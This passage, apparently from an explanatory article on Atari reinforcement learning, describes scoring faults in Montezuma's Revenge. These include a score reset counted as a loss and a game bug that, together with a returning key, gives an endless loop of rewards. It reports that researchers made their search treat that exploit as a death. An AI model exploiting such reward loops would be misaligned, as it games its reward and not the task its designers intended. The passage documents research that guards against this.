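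A scoring fault can also penalize good play. *First return, then explore* reports that the game's score counter resets to zero after a million points, which the Arcade Learning Environment recorded as a loss of a million. The researchers corrected this, and their agent then beat the human record of 1.2 million. They also found that the emulated game doesn't let a player on the last life reach the next level, so an agent that had sacrificed its other lives got stuck in the treasure room.

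Mhammedi and Cohan found another bug, which together with the returning key allows an endless loop of rewards. Their program searches for high-scoring games by copying the most promising positions. They made it treat the bug as a death, so that it would abandon any game that used the bug. They then trained agents backwards from the games it found, with no human recording. With sticky actions, these agents averaged 196,312 points, almost 20 times as many as Salimans and Chen's agent under the same condition.
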